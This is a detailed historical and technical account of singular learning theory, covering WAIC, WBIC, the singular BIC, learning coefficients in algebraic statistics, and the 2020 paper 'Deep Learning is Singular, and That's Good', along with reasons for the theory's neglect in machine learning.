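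Finding the exact β at which the posterior average of the loss equals the free energy would require knowing the free energy, but singular learning theory gives an approximation. At inverse temperature β, the average exceeds the loss of the best parameter by about λ/β, and the free energy exceeds it by about λ log n. These two amounts are equal when β = 1/log n, whatever λ is. In a model with λ = 6 and a thousand observations, the average exceeds the best parameter's loss by about 6 under the ordinary posterior (β = 1) and by about 41 under the flatter posterior (β = 1/log n).

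In *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion*, Watanabe tested WBIC on reduced-rank regression with six inputs, six outputs and a true rank of 3. WBIC chose the correct rank in all 100 data sets, each with 500 observations. Comparing two temperatures also gives an estimate of λ. For the correct rank, this estimate averaged 13.44, close to the exact value of 13.5. AI researchers later adapted this idea to trained networks.

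The experiment used a model favourable to WBIC. WBIC generally differs from the free energy by a random amount of order √(log n), but this fluctuation vanishes in regular models and in reduced-rank regression. In 2017, Nial Friel and colleagues tested WBIC on a wider range of models and found that it performed adequately with informative priors but could systematically overestimate the probability of the data, particularly in small samples.

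WBIC did not spread with WAIC, partly because it needs a separate sampling run at its own temperature, while WAIC can be computed from the posterior draws an analyst already has. Another reason is that Gelman and colleagues, who promoted WAIC, mentioned WBIC but set it aside because they seldom find the posterior probabilities of models useful.

Interest has come mainly from theorists. In *Learning under Singularity*, Liu and Suzuki (2024) proposed a criterion intended to improve on both WBIC and sBIC, an alternative from algebraic statistics. *An Asymptotic Equation Linking WAIC and WBIC in Singular Models* (2025) relates WAIC to WBIC, although the two use different temperatures.

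### What users learned of the theory

Gelman and colleagues covered singular learning theory in a short passage that refers readers to Watanabe for the large-sample behaviour of mixtures and overparameterized models, and they left out the derivation of WAIC. Gelman's 2014 post describes WAIC as based on a series expansion of cross-validation. That is a good way to understand the formula, but Watanabe derived WAIC from the equations of state before he proved its link to cross-validation.

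Some definitions became narrower as applied statisticians adopted WAIC. *Comparison of Bayesian predictive methods for model selection* (2015) says that Watanabe's proof gives WAIC a solid justification, and describes singular models as those with more than one true parameter. This description leaves out models such as a normal distribution with mean b³ when the true mean is zero. Its only true parameter is b = 0, but the model is singular because the Fisher information is zero there, and λ is 1/6 instead of 1/2.

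In applied work, Vehtari and colleagues used Watanabe's function F(α) to explain why WAIC and cross-validation diverge. Users now see warnings when k exceeds 0.7 or a variance exceeds 0.4, but these warnings came from importance sampling and simulation and do not test for relatively finite variance.

Software usually reports V as the "effective number of parameters", which can be confused with λ. In Watanabe's network with 18 parameters, V averaged about 15.8, while 2λ, the corresponding count for the free energy, was about 11.2. Vehtari and colleagues caution against overinterpreting V, because its purpose is to correct the training loss.

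## Algebraic statisticians and the singular BIC

WAIC and WBIC let statisticians avoid calculating the learning coefficient λ, but algebraic statisticians calculated it and looked for ways to use the values. Their field treats a statistical model as the solution set of polynomial equations. For example, two yes-or-no variables are independent exactly when their joint probabilities satisfy p₁₁p₂₂ = p₁₂p₂₁, so the independence model is a curved surface inside the set of all 2 × 2 tables. Models with hidden variables often give surfaces that cross themselves, and algebraic statisticians already had the algebra to study them. The most practical outcome was the singular BIC, or sBIC, which uses known learning coefficients in a BIC-like score.

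### Naive Bayes networks

In *Asymptotic Model Selection for Naive Bayesian Networks* (2005), Rusakov and Geiger, at the Technion in Haifa, applied Watanabe's method to a simple model with a hidden class. A doctor might use it to sort patients into two unknown groups by which of k symptoms they have. Within each group, the symptoms are independent. The model has 2k + 1 parameters: the size of one group and the frequency of each symptom in each group.

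For three or more symptoms, Rusakov and Geiger found three possible coefficients of log n:

| True distribution | Coefficient | With ten symptoms |
|---|---|---|
| At least three symptoms depend on the group | (2k + 1)/2 | 10.5 |
| Exactly two symptoms depend on the group | (2k − 1)/2 | 9.5 |
| All symptoms are independent | (k + 1)/2 | 5.5 |

BIC uses 10.5 in every case. For independent symptoms, the correct value is (k + 1)/2, because if one group is empty, its k symptom frequencies can take any value, which leaves k + 1 parameters that matter. Halving the number of parameters in the smallest model that generates the symptoms also works here, but it is unreliable in general. For two dependent symptoms it gives (k + 3)/2, or 6.5 with ten symptoms, instead of the correct 9.5.

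BIC's excess penalty does little harm when the data come from the smaller of two nested models, since BIC then selects the smaller model anyway. Rusakov and Geiger therefore constructed an example in which two wrong models fit equally well. BIC selects the one with fewer parameters, but the other has the higher marginal likelihood because its best-fitting distribution lies on a singularity. The marginal likelihood is the probability of the data under the model and prior, and its negative logarithm is the free energy.

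Their theorem assumes that the observed frequencies stop changing once the sample is large enough, which removes the randomness that Watanabe had worked to control. A user also has to know which row of the table applies. The 2002 conference version listed three remaining steps. The first was to find a formula for every naive Bayes network and every type of observed frequencies, which the paper had done only in part. The second was to find formulas that remain valid as the frequencies approach a singularity. The third was to develop an algorithm that works out the possible types of singularity from the data and applies the right formula. That algorithm would have solved a problem close to the one sBIC later addressed.

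### From Kullback–Leibler divergence to polynomial ideals

Bernd Sturmfels, a leading algebraic statistician at Berkeley, came to the subject through exact calculation. *Marginal Likelihood Integrals for Mixtures of Independence Models* (Lin, Sturmfels and Xu, 2008) showed that the marginal likelihood can be computed as an exact fraction for small discrete data sets. The likelihood is a polynomial in the parameters, so it can be expanded and integrated term by term.

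Suppose two coins land heads with probabilities a and b, and each toss uses the first coin with probability t and the second otherwise. With uniform priors on a, b and t, the probability of two heads in two tosses is the integral of (ta + (1 − t)b)² over all three. Expanding the square gives three terms, which integrate to 1/9, 1/12 and 1/9, for a total of 11/36. The number of terms grows with the sample size, so larger data sets need an approximation such as Watanabe's.

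A 2009 textbook by Mathias Drton, Sturmfels and Seth Sullivant, *Lectures on Algebraic Statistics*, introduced Watanabe's theory to the field. Shaowei Lin, a student at Berkeley, then put the calculation of λ into the language of polynomial ideals. Lin (2010), in *Ideal-Theoretic Strategies for Asymptotic Approximation of Marginal Likelihood Integrals*, considered models with finitely many outcomes, whose probabilities pᵢ(w) are usually polynomials. If the true probabilities qᵢ are all positive, the Kullback–Leibler divergence is

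K(w) = Σ qᵢ log(qᵢ/pᵢ(w)).

The logarithms make K awkward to resolve. But K lies between two constant multiples of Σ (pᵢ(w) − qᵢ)², so λ depends only on the ideal that the polynomials pᵢ(w) − qᵢ generate. Lin's theorem states that λ is half the real log canonical threshold of this ideal. (The factor of one half comes from his convention for ideals, which uses the square root of the sum of squares.)

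Watanabe and his colleagues had already used special cases of this idea, including replacing one list of polynomials with another in reduced-rank regression. Lin proved the general statement and developed rules for using it. Lin (2011) called these ideals fiber ideals because their zeros are the parameters that all give the same distribution. He also included them in his doctoral thesis that year.

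His main example is a 3 × 3 table of 132 schizophrenic patients, from a study that looked for a connection between recovery time and visits from relatives (Lin, 2012, *What is Singular Learning Theory?*). The model assumes two hidden groups of patients, with the two variables independent within each group. It has nine parameters, one for the size of a group and four for the row and column probabilities in each group.

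Suppose that the two variables are in fact independent in the whole population. There are then several ways for the model to fit:

- One group can be empty. After a change of coordinates, the ideal consists of four separate coordinates and the size t of the empty group. The threshold is 4 + 1 = 5, so λ = 5/2.
- Both groups can be the same. Four coordinates again separate, but the rest of the ideal consists of the products of one pair of parameters with another pair. Its threshold is 2, so λ = 3 and m = 2.

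The smallest value determines the free energy, so λ = 5/2. If the true distribution requires both groups and every cell has positive probability, λ = 7/2. BIC with nine parameters would use 9/2. For 132 patients, these three values give penalties of 12.2, 17.1 and 22.0.

Lin also examined true parameters on the edge of the parameter space, where part of the surrounding volume is missing and λ can be larger. This matters in model selection because a smaller model often lies on the boundary of a larger one, as here when a group is empty. He extended the Newton diagram method to ideals and wrote software that computes the resulting upper bound on λ and checks whether it is exact. No program could compute λ in general, and existing programs for resolving singularities could not handle statistical problems of this size.

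### Trees and the 2011 workshop

Piotr Zwiernik extended the work on naive Bayes networks to trees in *An asymptotic approximation of the marginal likelihood for general Markov models* (2010). In these models, the observed variables are at the tips of a tree and the inner nodes are hidden, as in an evolutionary tree with unobserved ancestral species. A naive Bayes network is the special case with a single inner node.

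In December 2011, Sturmfels, Watanabe and the statistician Russell Steele brought the two communities together for five days in California. The American Institute of Mathematics wrote in its announcement that the wider statistical community had not yet absorbed singular learning theory or even cited it much. The organizers wanted statisticians to learn about resolution of singularities, and geometers to learn which statistical models still needed it.

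*AIM 2011 Singular Learning Theory slides* includes talks by Drton on reduced-rank regression, Lin and Aoyagi on learning coefficients, and Anton Leykin on computing those coefficients by symbolic and numerical methods. Martyn Plummer, who wrote the Bayesian sampling program JAGS, spoke on model selection. The institute lists Watanabe's WBIC paper among the results of the workshop, and Drton and Plummer began their work on sBIC there.

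### A penalty that depends on the answer

Drton and Plummer (2013), in *A Bayesian information criterion for singular models*, start from an obstacle to using λ in practice. Suppose a statistician is deciding whether data come from one normal distribution or a mixture of two, all with variance 1. The two-component model has λ = 3/4 if one component generated the data and λ = 3/2 if two did. So the correct penalty depends on the number of components, which the statistician is trying to find out.

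The difference shows up even in small samples. Drton and Plummer simulated 200 data sets at each of several sample sizes from 50 to 100, and computed each marginal likelihood from ten million draws from the prior. The penalty grew like 1.49 log n for data from two well-separated components, close to the theoretical coefficient of 1.5, and like 0.81 log n for data from a single normal distribution, compared with a theoretical 0.75.

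Estimating the true distribution and looking up its λ does not help. The lookup would nearly always return 3/2, however close the two fitted means were, because they are almost never exactly equal. Averaging λ over the posterior of the mixture model fails in the same way, because that posterior gives zero probability to the exact one-component case.

Drton and Plummer's solution is to average over the competing models. For a model i and each model j that it contains (including i itself), let

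Lᵢⱼ = (maximum likelihood of model i) · n^(−λᵢⱼ) · (log n)^(mᵢⱼ − 1),

where λᵢⱼ and mᵢⱼ are the values for model i when a typical distribution in model j generated the data. This is the approximate marginal likelihood of model i if j is the smallest true model. The overall approximation Lᵢ is a weighted average of the Lᵢⱼ, in which the weight of each j is proportional to the marginal likelihood of model j.

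The weights are themselves unknown, so Drton and Plummer replace them with the approximations Lⱼ. The result is a set of equations with the Lᵢ on both sides. The smallest model has only one term, and its L₁ is the exponential of its ordinary BIC. For the next model,

L₂ = (L₁·L₂₁ + L₂·L₂₂)/(L₁ + L₂),

which is a quadratic equation for L₂ with exactly one positive solution. One can then solve for the larger models in turn. The sBIC of model i is log Lᵢ. Drton and Plummer describe the equations as heuristic, because they substituted approximations into a formula that holds for the exact values. If all the models are regular, sBIC is the same as BIC.

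### One component or two, with numbers

In the normal example, the coefficients are λ₁₁ = 1/2, λ₂₁ = 3/4 and λ₂₂ = 3/2, all with m = 1. If n = 100 and every likelihood is measured relative to the best one-component fit, then L₁ = 100^(−1/2) = 0.1.

Suppose that a second component raises the maximum log-likelihood by 3, which multiplies the likelihood by e³, or about 20.1. Then L₂₁ = 20.1/31.6 = 0.635 and L₂₂ = 20.1/1,000 = 0.0201. The quadratic equation is

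L₂² + 0.0799·L₂ − 0.0635 = 0,

and its positive solution is L₂ = 0.215. This is larger than L₁, so sBIC chooses two components. BIC would use L₂₂ = 0.0201 and choose one. If both models are equally probable beforehand, the results for different gains in log-likelihood are:

| Gain | sBIC penalty | BIC penalty | Probability of two components, sBIC | Probability of two components, BIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
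| 1 | 3.9 | 6.9 | 36% | 3% |
| 3 | 4.5 | 6.9 | 68% | 17% |
| 8 | 6.4 | 6.9 | 98% | 97% |

The sBIC penalty rises from near ¾ log n = 3.5 towards 3/2 log n = 6.9 as the evidence for a second component grows, so the two criteria disagree mainly when that evidence is weak. The gain must reach 4.6 for BIC to select two components, but only 1.8 for sBIC. The sBIC threshold in this example is about ¼ log n + log 2, which rises slowly with n, and chance will sometimes produce a gain that large.

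Drton and Plummer proved that the probability that sBIC chooses the smallest true model tends to one. BIC is also consistent in many singular problems. The advantage of sBIC over BIC is that, for a true model, it differs from the log marginal likelihood by a bounded amount. Both results require the likelihood ratios between true models to stay bounded. This condition fails for normal mixtures with unbounded means, where the log-likelihood ratio grows at Hartigan's log log n rate.

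### Simulations

Drton and Plummer compared BIC and sBIC on reduced-rank regression with 10 outputs, 15 inputs and a true rank of 5, using Aoyagi and Watanabe's exact coefficients. The true matrix had nonzero singular values of 1.2, 1.0, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4. With 300 observations, sBIC found the correct rank in the vast majority of 200 data sets, while BIC chose rank 3 or 4 in nearly all of them. With 1,000 observations, each criterion chose the wrong rank twice.

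BIC chooses too low a rank at n = 300 because its penalty exceeds the improvement in fit. The weakest direction adds about 300 × 0.4²/2 = 24 to the log-likelihood, apart from any gain from fitting noise. Moving from rank 4 to rank 5 adds 16 dimensions, so BIC's penalty increases by 8 log n, or about 46. If the true rank were 4, the learning coefficient would rise only from 42 to 45, for an added penalty of 3 log n, or about 17. At n = 1,000, the direction adds about 80 to the log-likelihood and BIC's added penalty is about 55, so BIC includes the direction too.

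In the same simulations, WBIC's choices varied more than sBIC's. Drton and Plummer did not consider the comparison fair, because they had used the default prior from Watanabe's code and better tuning could have improved WBIC.

They tested on real data whether sBIC comes closer than BIC to a full Bayesian analysis. One data set contained 143 observations of exchange rates for six currencies, which analysts had modeled with a few hidden factors. Two earlier Monte Carlo analyses had put the probability of two factors at 88% and 98%. BIC overstated the certainty of two factors, and sBIC was closer to the Monte Carlo results. On a well-known set of galaxy velocities, BIC gave its highest scores to mixtures of three to five normal distributions, whereas sBIC scored six highest, followed closely by five. The sBIC result was again closer to the Monte Carlo analysis, although such agreement depends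 on the priors in that analysis.

Drton and Plummer did not have exact coefficients for several mixture models, so they used upper bounds, and the prior then became important. In latent class analysis, which generalizes the naive Bayes network to more than two classes, each surplus class adds at most φ/2 to λ, where φ is a constant in the prior on the class sizes. They simulated 100 data sets, each with 50 people from four equally large classes answering eight yes-or-no questions. BIC selected four classes in only 3 data sets, while sBIC with φ = 4 did so in 85.

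With φ = 1, which corresponds to a uniform prior on the class sizes, the most obvious Bayesian choice, sBIC almost always chose six classes, the largest number allowed. The penalty for a surplus class is then only ½ log n, or 3.1 at n = 500, although the class adds nine parameters. In a regular model, nine useless parameters would raise the maximum log-likelihood by 4.5 on average, which is more than this penalty. Drton and Plummer recommended setting φ to half the number of questions or slightly more, because this worked well in simulations.

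### Discussion at the Royal Statistical Society

Drton and Plummer presented the paper to the Royal Statistical Society in London on 5 October 2016, the date given in the abstract of a published comment. In *A Bayesian Information Criterion for Singular Models* (JAGS News), Plummer also announced an R package by Luca Weihs that implements the method. The journal version, Drton and Plummer (2017), is 58 pages long.

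The most critical comments came from Christian Robert and Judith Rousseau, whose work on mixtures had supplied some of the bounds. In *Some comments about A Bayesian criterion for singular models* (2016), they objected that users must know λ and m in advance for every pair of models. BIC is popular because non-statisticians can apply it to almost anything, and sBIC loses that advantage.

Upper bounds on λ only partly answer this objection. The proof of consistency works with any numbers that increase in the right order, so sBIC can still find the correct model in large samples. But the proof that sBIC tracks the marginal likelihood needs the exact coefficients. With only bounds, sBIC has a milder penalty than BIC, but it lacks the full Bayesian justification.

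Robert and Rousseau also asked why anyone who wants a Bayesian answer should not compute the marginal likelihood itself. BIC is often defended on the grounds that it spares the user from choosing a prior, but they pointed out that this holds only for large samples and that priors can be highly influential in singular models. The latent class simulations support them on this point. The stronger argument for sBIC is that it takes less computation. It needs only the maximum likelihood of each model, while Drton and Plummer's simple Monte Carlo method took ten million draws for a mixture with three parameters. That advantage shrinks when there are many candidate models, because sBIC requires fitting all the submodels of each one.

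Friel, McKeone and colleagues (2016) pointed out in their discussion of the paper that WBIC, unlike sBIC, needs no learning coefficients, but requires sampling and an explicit prior. They wondered whether sBIC would avoid the overestimates they had found with WBIC in normal mixtures.

Drton, Lin, Weihs and Zwiernik applied sBIC to tree models for normally distributed data in *Marginal likelihood and model selection for Gaussian latent tree and forest models* (2014). A forest is a collection of separate trees, and one forest need not contain another, so the candidate models do not form a single chain as mixture models do. sBIC still applies because it averages each model only with the models inside it. Drton and Plummer hoped sBIC would encourage others to calculate learning coefficients, because each new value now had a practical use.

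### The algebraic geometry of neural networks

A newer group of algebraic geometers studies neural networks directly. *Algebra Unveils Deep Learning* (2025) calls this programme neuroalgebraic geometry. Its central object is the neuromanifold, the set of all functions a given network can compute. Polynomial equations and inequalities describe this set if the activation function is a polynomial. For example, the neuromanifold of a linear network consists of all matrices up to a certain rank.

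The learning coefficient depends on more than the neuromanifold, because it measures how much parameter volume lies near a function. For example, linear networks with layers of width 4 have the same neuromanifold at every depth, but λ at the zero matrix is lower for deep networks than for shallow ones.

In *Singular Learning and Occam's Razor in Deep Monomial Networks* (2026), Kohn, Marchetti and colleagues come closer to singular learning theory by studying the map from parameters to functions. In their networks, each hidden unit raises its input to a fixed power r. They look for the map's critical points, where its Jacobian (the matrix of first derivatives) has a lower rank than usual. They prove that if r is large enough, the critical points are exactly the parameters where some hidden unit is inactive or redundant and can therefore be removed without changing the function.

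This resembles Fukumizu's 1990s result for a single hidden layer of sigmoid units, but it applies to networks of any depth. The proof uses Mason's theorem, which limits how polynomials with many repeated factors can add up to zero. If the Jacobian lost rank anywhere else, high powers of different polynomials would have to cancel in a way the theorem rules out. But the proof works only when the power r is very large, above 18 for a network with two layers of width 2 and above 72,900 for three layers of width 10.

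Kohn and colleagues use the learning coefficient, λ, to explain why critical points matter, but their theorem does not involve it. They note that λ is half the rank of the Jacobian if the quadratic approximation to K is exact, and infer that learning favours critical points. But the approximation is often not exact at critical points. In the one-unit network a·(bx)^r, with b = 0 and a not zero, the Jacobian has rank 0, so the formula gives λ = 0. K actually behaves like b^(2r), so λ = 1/(2r). This is low, which agrees with their general conclusion, but the rank does not give its value. Rusakov and Geiger had found a similar problem in 2005, when the maximum rank of the Jacobian gave the correct coefficient for two dependent symptoms but the wrong one for independent symptoms.

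## The 2020 paper "Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good" and the neglect before it

By 2020 applied statisticians were routinely computing WAIC, but few deep learning researchers used the theory behind it. That October, Murfet, Wei and colleagues (2020) presented *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good* as an invitation to singular learning theory, which in their view had made little headway among deep learning theorists. The main theorems they used were Watanabe's. They added an argument addressed to people who train networks, along with experiments that are weaker than the argument.

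### An algebraic geometer and a statistician

All six authors worked in the School of Mathematics and Statistics at the University of Melbourne. Daniel Murfet was an algebraic geometer. The university's *Dr Daniel MURFET* page gives his other interests as mathematical logic and topological field theories, and the recent papers it lists are all in pure mathematics.

Murfet told Filan (2024), in episode 31 of the podcast AXRP, that two results made him take deep learning seriously. One was AlphaGo, the program that beat a leading Go player in 2016. The other was a 2017 paper by Joel Hestness and colleagues, who found that neural networks' errors fall along predictable curves as the data sets grow. He looked for a way into the subject through mathematics he already knew, and opened Watanabe's 2009 book. At first he thought geometry could not possibly be useful for statistics, so he put the book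 away and came back to it later.

Susan Wei was a lecturer in data science who worked on statistics and deep learning. Murfet recalls that he and Wei began by asking whether anyone could estimate λ accurately in a large network, and that he was extremely pessimistic about it. Their co-authors were Mingming Gong, a machine-learning researcher; Hui Li, a doctoral student trained in biostatistics; Jesse Gell-Redman, who studied partial differential equations; and Thomas Quella, a mathematical physicist.

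### Flat minima and the Laplace approximation

Many deep learning researchers believed that a network generalizes well if training ends in a flat minimum, where small changes to the parameters barely raise the loss. The idea goes back to papers by Geoffrey Hinton and Drew van Camp in 1993 and by Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber in 1997. Researchers usually measure flatness with the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. The Laplace approximation, which is used to derive BIC, replaces the posterior near its peak with a normal distribution whose covariance is the inverse of the Hessian.

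Murfet and colleagues show that this inverse does not exist at any true parameter of a network with rectified linear units, apart from trivial cases. Such a unit outputs its input if the input is positive, and zero otherwise, so doubling the bias and all the weights that feed into the unit and halving the weights that lead out of it leaves the network's function unchanged. For example, 2·ReLU(3x) equals 1·ReLU(6x). A flat direction therefore runs through every true parameter, and the Hessian has determinant zero there.

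Pruning makes the Fisher information matrix invertible in Fukumizu's sigmoid perceptrons, but not here. Fixing the size of each unit's incoming weights would remove the freedom to rescale, but that freedom is only one source of degeneracy.

Their case against flatness uses volume. Suppose that near a minimum

K(w) = c₁w₁² + … + c_k w_k²,

where k may be smaller than the number of parameters d. The volume of parameters with K ≤ ε is proportional to ε^(k/2)/√(c₁···c_k). The curvatures c₁, …, c_k only multiply the volume by a constant, while k sets how fast it shrinks, and λ = k/2. Measures of flatness that look only at the curvatures therefore miss the part that matters most for large samples.

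At ordinary sample sizes, curvature can determine which of two equally good minima has more posterior mass, even though the one with the lower λ has more when the sample is large enough. For example, a model with ten parameters might have two such minima, each with a uniform prior on the cube from −1 to 1. At the first, K is 0.1 times the sum of all ten squares, so λ = 5. At the second, K is the sum of only eight squares, so λ = 4. The second has more posterior mass once n exceeds about 80,000, but at n = 1,000 the first still has nearly 80 times as much.

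### Averaging over the last layers

Murfet and colleagues also concluded that Bayesian averaging should predict better than a single trained network. They drew on Watanabe's 2009 book, which had shown that in singular models averaging generally has a smaller expected error than a single fitted parameter, whereas in regular models the two errors are equal to leading order.

Nobody can compute the full average for a large network, so they tested a substitute that takes less computation. They trained small networks with three inputs and three outputs by gradient descent, froze the early layers, and sampled only the weights of the last layer or the last two. The early part had one or five hidden layers of five rectified linear units each. The last two layers had 18 weights and were either linear or had rectified linear units between them. A randomly initialized network of the same form generated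 the data. For each setting, they used 30 training sets per sample size n and 10,000 test points, and fitted the slope of the generalization error against 1/n. A slope of 5 means an error of about 0.005 at n = 1,000.

| Last two layers | Hidden layers before them | Sampling the last two layers | Sampling the last layer | Gradient descent alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1 | 9.7 | 6.4 | 10.7 |
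| Linear | 5 | 1.29 | 1.30 | 1.44 |
| Rectified linear | 1 | 3.1 | 3.2 | 5.3 |
| Rectified linear | 5 | 0.84 | 1.5 | 2.0 |

Averaging helped in every row of the table. The improvement was larger when they trained with mini-batches of 32 examples, as practitioners usually do. With mini-batches, rectified linear units and one earlier hidden layer, the slope was 35.6 for gradient descent alone and 10.7 with sampling in the last layer. They were surprised that sampling two layers often did not beat sampling one, and suspected that the sampler works poorly where the model is singular.

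The column for gradient descent alone deserves more attention than it got. The networks in the first row have at least 48 weights, so a regular model of that size would have a slope of at least 24 in large samples. With five earlier hidden layers, that slope would be at least 74. Gradient descent reached slopes of 1.44 and 2.0, so most of the advantage over parameter counting appeared before any averaging. Singular learning theory did not predict this, because it has no theorem about where gradient descent ends up.

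The paper's results for the Laplace approximation are hard to accept. When the approximation is applied to the last layer alone, the earlier layers are frozen, so the output is linear in the last layer's weights. The noise and the prior are both normal, which makes the posterior exactly normal, and a correct Laplace approximation should nearly match the sampler. The paper instead reports slopes between about 1,100 and 2,200 and takes them as confirmation that the approximation performs poorly. Errors hundreds of times larger than the sampler's probably came from the implementation or from numerical trouble, and they are weak evidence about singularity.

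The paper also reports experiments in which the truth was unrealizable, but they provide only weak evidence that averaging still helps. The preprint lists identical numbers for full-batch and mini-batch training in that case, so at least one set must be a mistake. With five earlier hidden layers, the fitted lines for sampling and for gradient descent explained less than 30% of the variation in error.

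### Estimating λ for a network with 21 parameters

In another experiment, Murfet and colleagues tested whether λ rises as the true function becomes more complex. The model had two inputs, five hidden rectified linear units and 21 parameters. The true functions used three, four or five units, arranged symmetrically around the centre of a square of inputs. With 1,000 observations, they sampled the posterior at five temperatures and estimated λ from the slope of the average loss against temperature. This method extends the two-temperature method in Watanabe's WBIC paper.

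The estimates were 0.526, 0.540 and 0.555, compared with 10.5 for a regular model. Because the theory does not strictly cover rectified linear units, they repeated the experiment with a smooth approximation and got almost the same values. They took the upward trend as confirmation, but it is weak evidence because each step is about 0.015 and most of the estimates have a standard deviation above 0.02.

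The estimate for five units cannot be right. At that truth every unit is in use, and each switches on along a different line through the square. A small change to a unit's parameters adds a function of the form p + qx₁ + rx₂ on the side where the unit is active. The five units give 15 independent changes, and the output constant gives one more. The remaining five directions are the exact rescalings described above. K is therefore quadratic in 16 directions and flat in five, so λ is 8. Murfet and colleagues had calculated the same value for a quadratic K, but they concluded from their estimate that K was not quadratic.

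A model with one effective parameter would give an estimate near ½. The likely explanation is that the sampler hardly ever visited the true parameters. The prior was very wide, with a standard deviation of 50, and the temperatures cut the weight of the 1,000 observations to that of about 100. As a result, most of the posterior probably lay where all five units are inactive on the whole square, so only the output constant affected the fit. Watanabe's 2024 review describes the same behaviour in small samples. The problem did not show in the regressions, because the points lay close to a straight line in every case.

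### Publication and early readers

The preprint is dated 23 October 2020. *IEEE Transactions on Neural Networks and Learning Systems* received the manuscript on 30 August 2021 and accepted it on 1 April 2022, after two revisions. In the published version of *Deep Learning Is Singular, and That's Good*, Wei, Murfet and colleagues (2022) kept the argument and the experiments but interpreted the experiments more cautiously. They added that sampling the last layers is not full Bayesian averaging, which might explain the small gains in the deeper networks. They also said that, to their knowledge, the law λ/n had experimental support only in small reduced-rank regression models. These additions read like answers to referees, but that is a guess, because the journal does not publish its referees' reports.

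The paper had few readers at first. Gietelink Oldenziel (2021) gave a talk on singular models, *Singular Information Geometry*, in May 2021, and later asked Murfet whether the theory could help with AI alignment. DanielFilan reproduces an online seminar's reading list, which includes the paper, Watanabe's two books, and four master's theses from 2021 and 2022 on subjects such as phase transitions and structural degeneracy in neural networks. Murfet said in 2024 that about ten times as many people were interested in the theory as when he and Wei began.

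### What machine-learning theorists had overlooked

Watanabe had presented his theorem in English at NIPS in 1999 and 2000, so poor access is not a good explanation for twenty years of neglect.

Theorists had already noticed that neural networks are degenerate. Levent Sagun and colleagues reported in 2016 that most eigenvalues of the Hessian are close to zero. Two papers that used the Laplace approximation to explain generalization, one by Samuel Smith and Quoc Le in 2017 and the other by Yao Zhang and colleagues in 2018, acknowledged that the approximation was inappropriate for degenerate models. Sun and Nielsen (2019), in *A Geometric Modeling of Occam's Razor in Deep Learning*, observed that the standard theory of regular models cannot explain why huge networks perform well, and built their own account from information geometry. None of these researchers used Watanabe's solution as their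 starting point.

### Difficult geometry and few worked examples

When participants explain the neglect, they most often mention the mathematics, and it is well documented that the theory was hard to learn. Murfet and colleagues say a reader has to know Bayesian statistics, empirical processes and algebraic geometry. But Murfet already knew the geometry and still dismissed Watanabe's book at first.

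The geometry discouraged people from extending the theory, but it does not explain why so few cited the results. Anyone can use the formula λ/n without resolving a singularity, just as users of WAIC do not need to know where it comes from. Algebraic statisticians, who had the necessary training, were working on the theory by 2009, but they mostly applied it to models with hidden variables rather than deep networks.

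The shortage of known coefficients is documented too, and it probably mattered more. Murfet told Filan that much of the theory had advanced at the rate of one doctoral student per model. According to the 2020 paper, nobody had exact values or an estimation procedure for modern deep networks. In *Neural networks generalize because of this one weird trick*, an introduction for a general audience, Jesse Hoogland wrote that theorists were still working on tanh networks with one layer. A deep learning researcher who accepted every theorem could not have given λ for any network in use, and the failed estimate for 21 parameters shows that sampling was not an easy alternative. The subject grew quickly after researchers found a less computationally demanding method of estimation, which fits this explanation, though interest from AI safety researchers grew over the same years.

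Murfet also said that, as far as he knew, only Watanabe and his collaborators had really studied how the posterior of a singular model changes as data accumulate. That is nearly true for neural networks but too strong for the theory as a whole, given the work in Haifa, Berkeley and elsewhere, and Murfet himself mentions a large literature on other models. The theory had also found practical uses in Japan, and Watanabe's *Algebraic Geometry and Statistical Theory* (2021) includes a short history of them. The work was concentrated in one group, but it is unclear whether this caused the neglect. A small group with little funding could train few students to take the subject to other universities, but the group may also have stayed small because outsiders took no interest.

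### A field with other questions

One explanation for the neglect is that machine learning researchers had turned away from neural networks just as Watanabe published. Support vector machines were popular in the early 2000s. Training one is a convex problem, so it has no bad local minima and none of the crossings that singular learning theory deals with. The dates fit, but this explanation is conjecture, since none of the participants quoted here gives it as a reason. It also covers only the first half of the period. Deep learning was taking off again by about 2012, and theorists then spent years asking why networks with more parameters than data generalize, which is close to the question Watanabe's theorem addresses.

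The survey of generalization theory in the 2020 paper is better evidence that theorists were looking for a different kind of answer. It covers 16 works, none of them about singular learning theory. It starts with classical measures of capacity such as the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, which is the largest number of points that a model can label in every possible way. These measures give guarantees that hold whatever the true distribution is. In 2017 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues showed that deep networks can fit completely random labels, so their capacity is too large for these guarantees to be useful. The later works in the survey look for sharper bounds or study gradient descent in very wide networks. The survey is short and was written to show that the paper's own approach was different, so it is only modest evidence about the whole field.

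Still, λ does not fit easily into that tradition, because it depends on the unknown true distribution and so cannot be stated in advance as a guarantee. Many theorists also thought they could do without it. *Position*, a 2025 paper arguing that deep learning is not so mysterious, holds that long-standing frameworks can explain how networks generalize, and a reader convinced of this has little reason to learn about resolution of singularities. One of these frameworks is PAC-Bayes, which bounds the error of a distribution over parameters in terms of how far that distribution has moved from the prior.

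### A Bayesian theory and networks trained by gradient descent

The best-documented obstacle is that the theory does not match practice. Watanabe's theorems concern averages over the posterior in large samples. Practitioners instead train one network by stochastic gradient descent, which estimates each step from a small batch of data, and the network often has more parameters than they have observations. Murfet and colleagues listed the relation between gradient descent and the posterior first among their open problems. Four years later Murfet told Filan that nobody had addressed the gap systematically and that he did not expect a solution soon. In 2026 Hennick and De Baerdemacker, in *Almost Bayesian*, still called the relation a long-standing open question. Their partial answer is that gradient descent, if run for long enough, settles into a version of the posterior modified to account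 for which regions the training process can reach.

The large-sample assumption is a separate difficulty, and *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* later based an objection on it. The 2020 paper had already noted a sign of the problem. The theorem predicts that doubling the data halves the excess error, but the loss of language models falls much more slowly, following the power laws that Hestness and others had measured. Murfet and colleagues suggested that this might be a new phenomenon for the theory to explain when the truth is unrealizable, but they did not derive it.

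It is reasonable to infer that these gaps put theorists off. Unrealistic assumptions alone did not deter them, since many took up the neural tangent kernel from 2018. The kernel describes training in the limit of infinitely wide networks, where the parameters hardly move and training reduces to linear regression on a fixed set of features. Murfet doubts that it explains much about training beyond the earliest phase. But it came out of an analysis of gradient descent, the method that everyone was using. In 2020 researchers could not yet use singular learning theory to learn anything definite about their own training runs.

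## How the theory reached AI alignment researchers, 2022 to 2023

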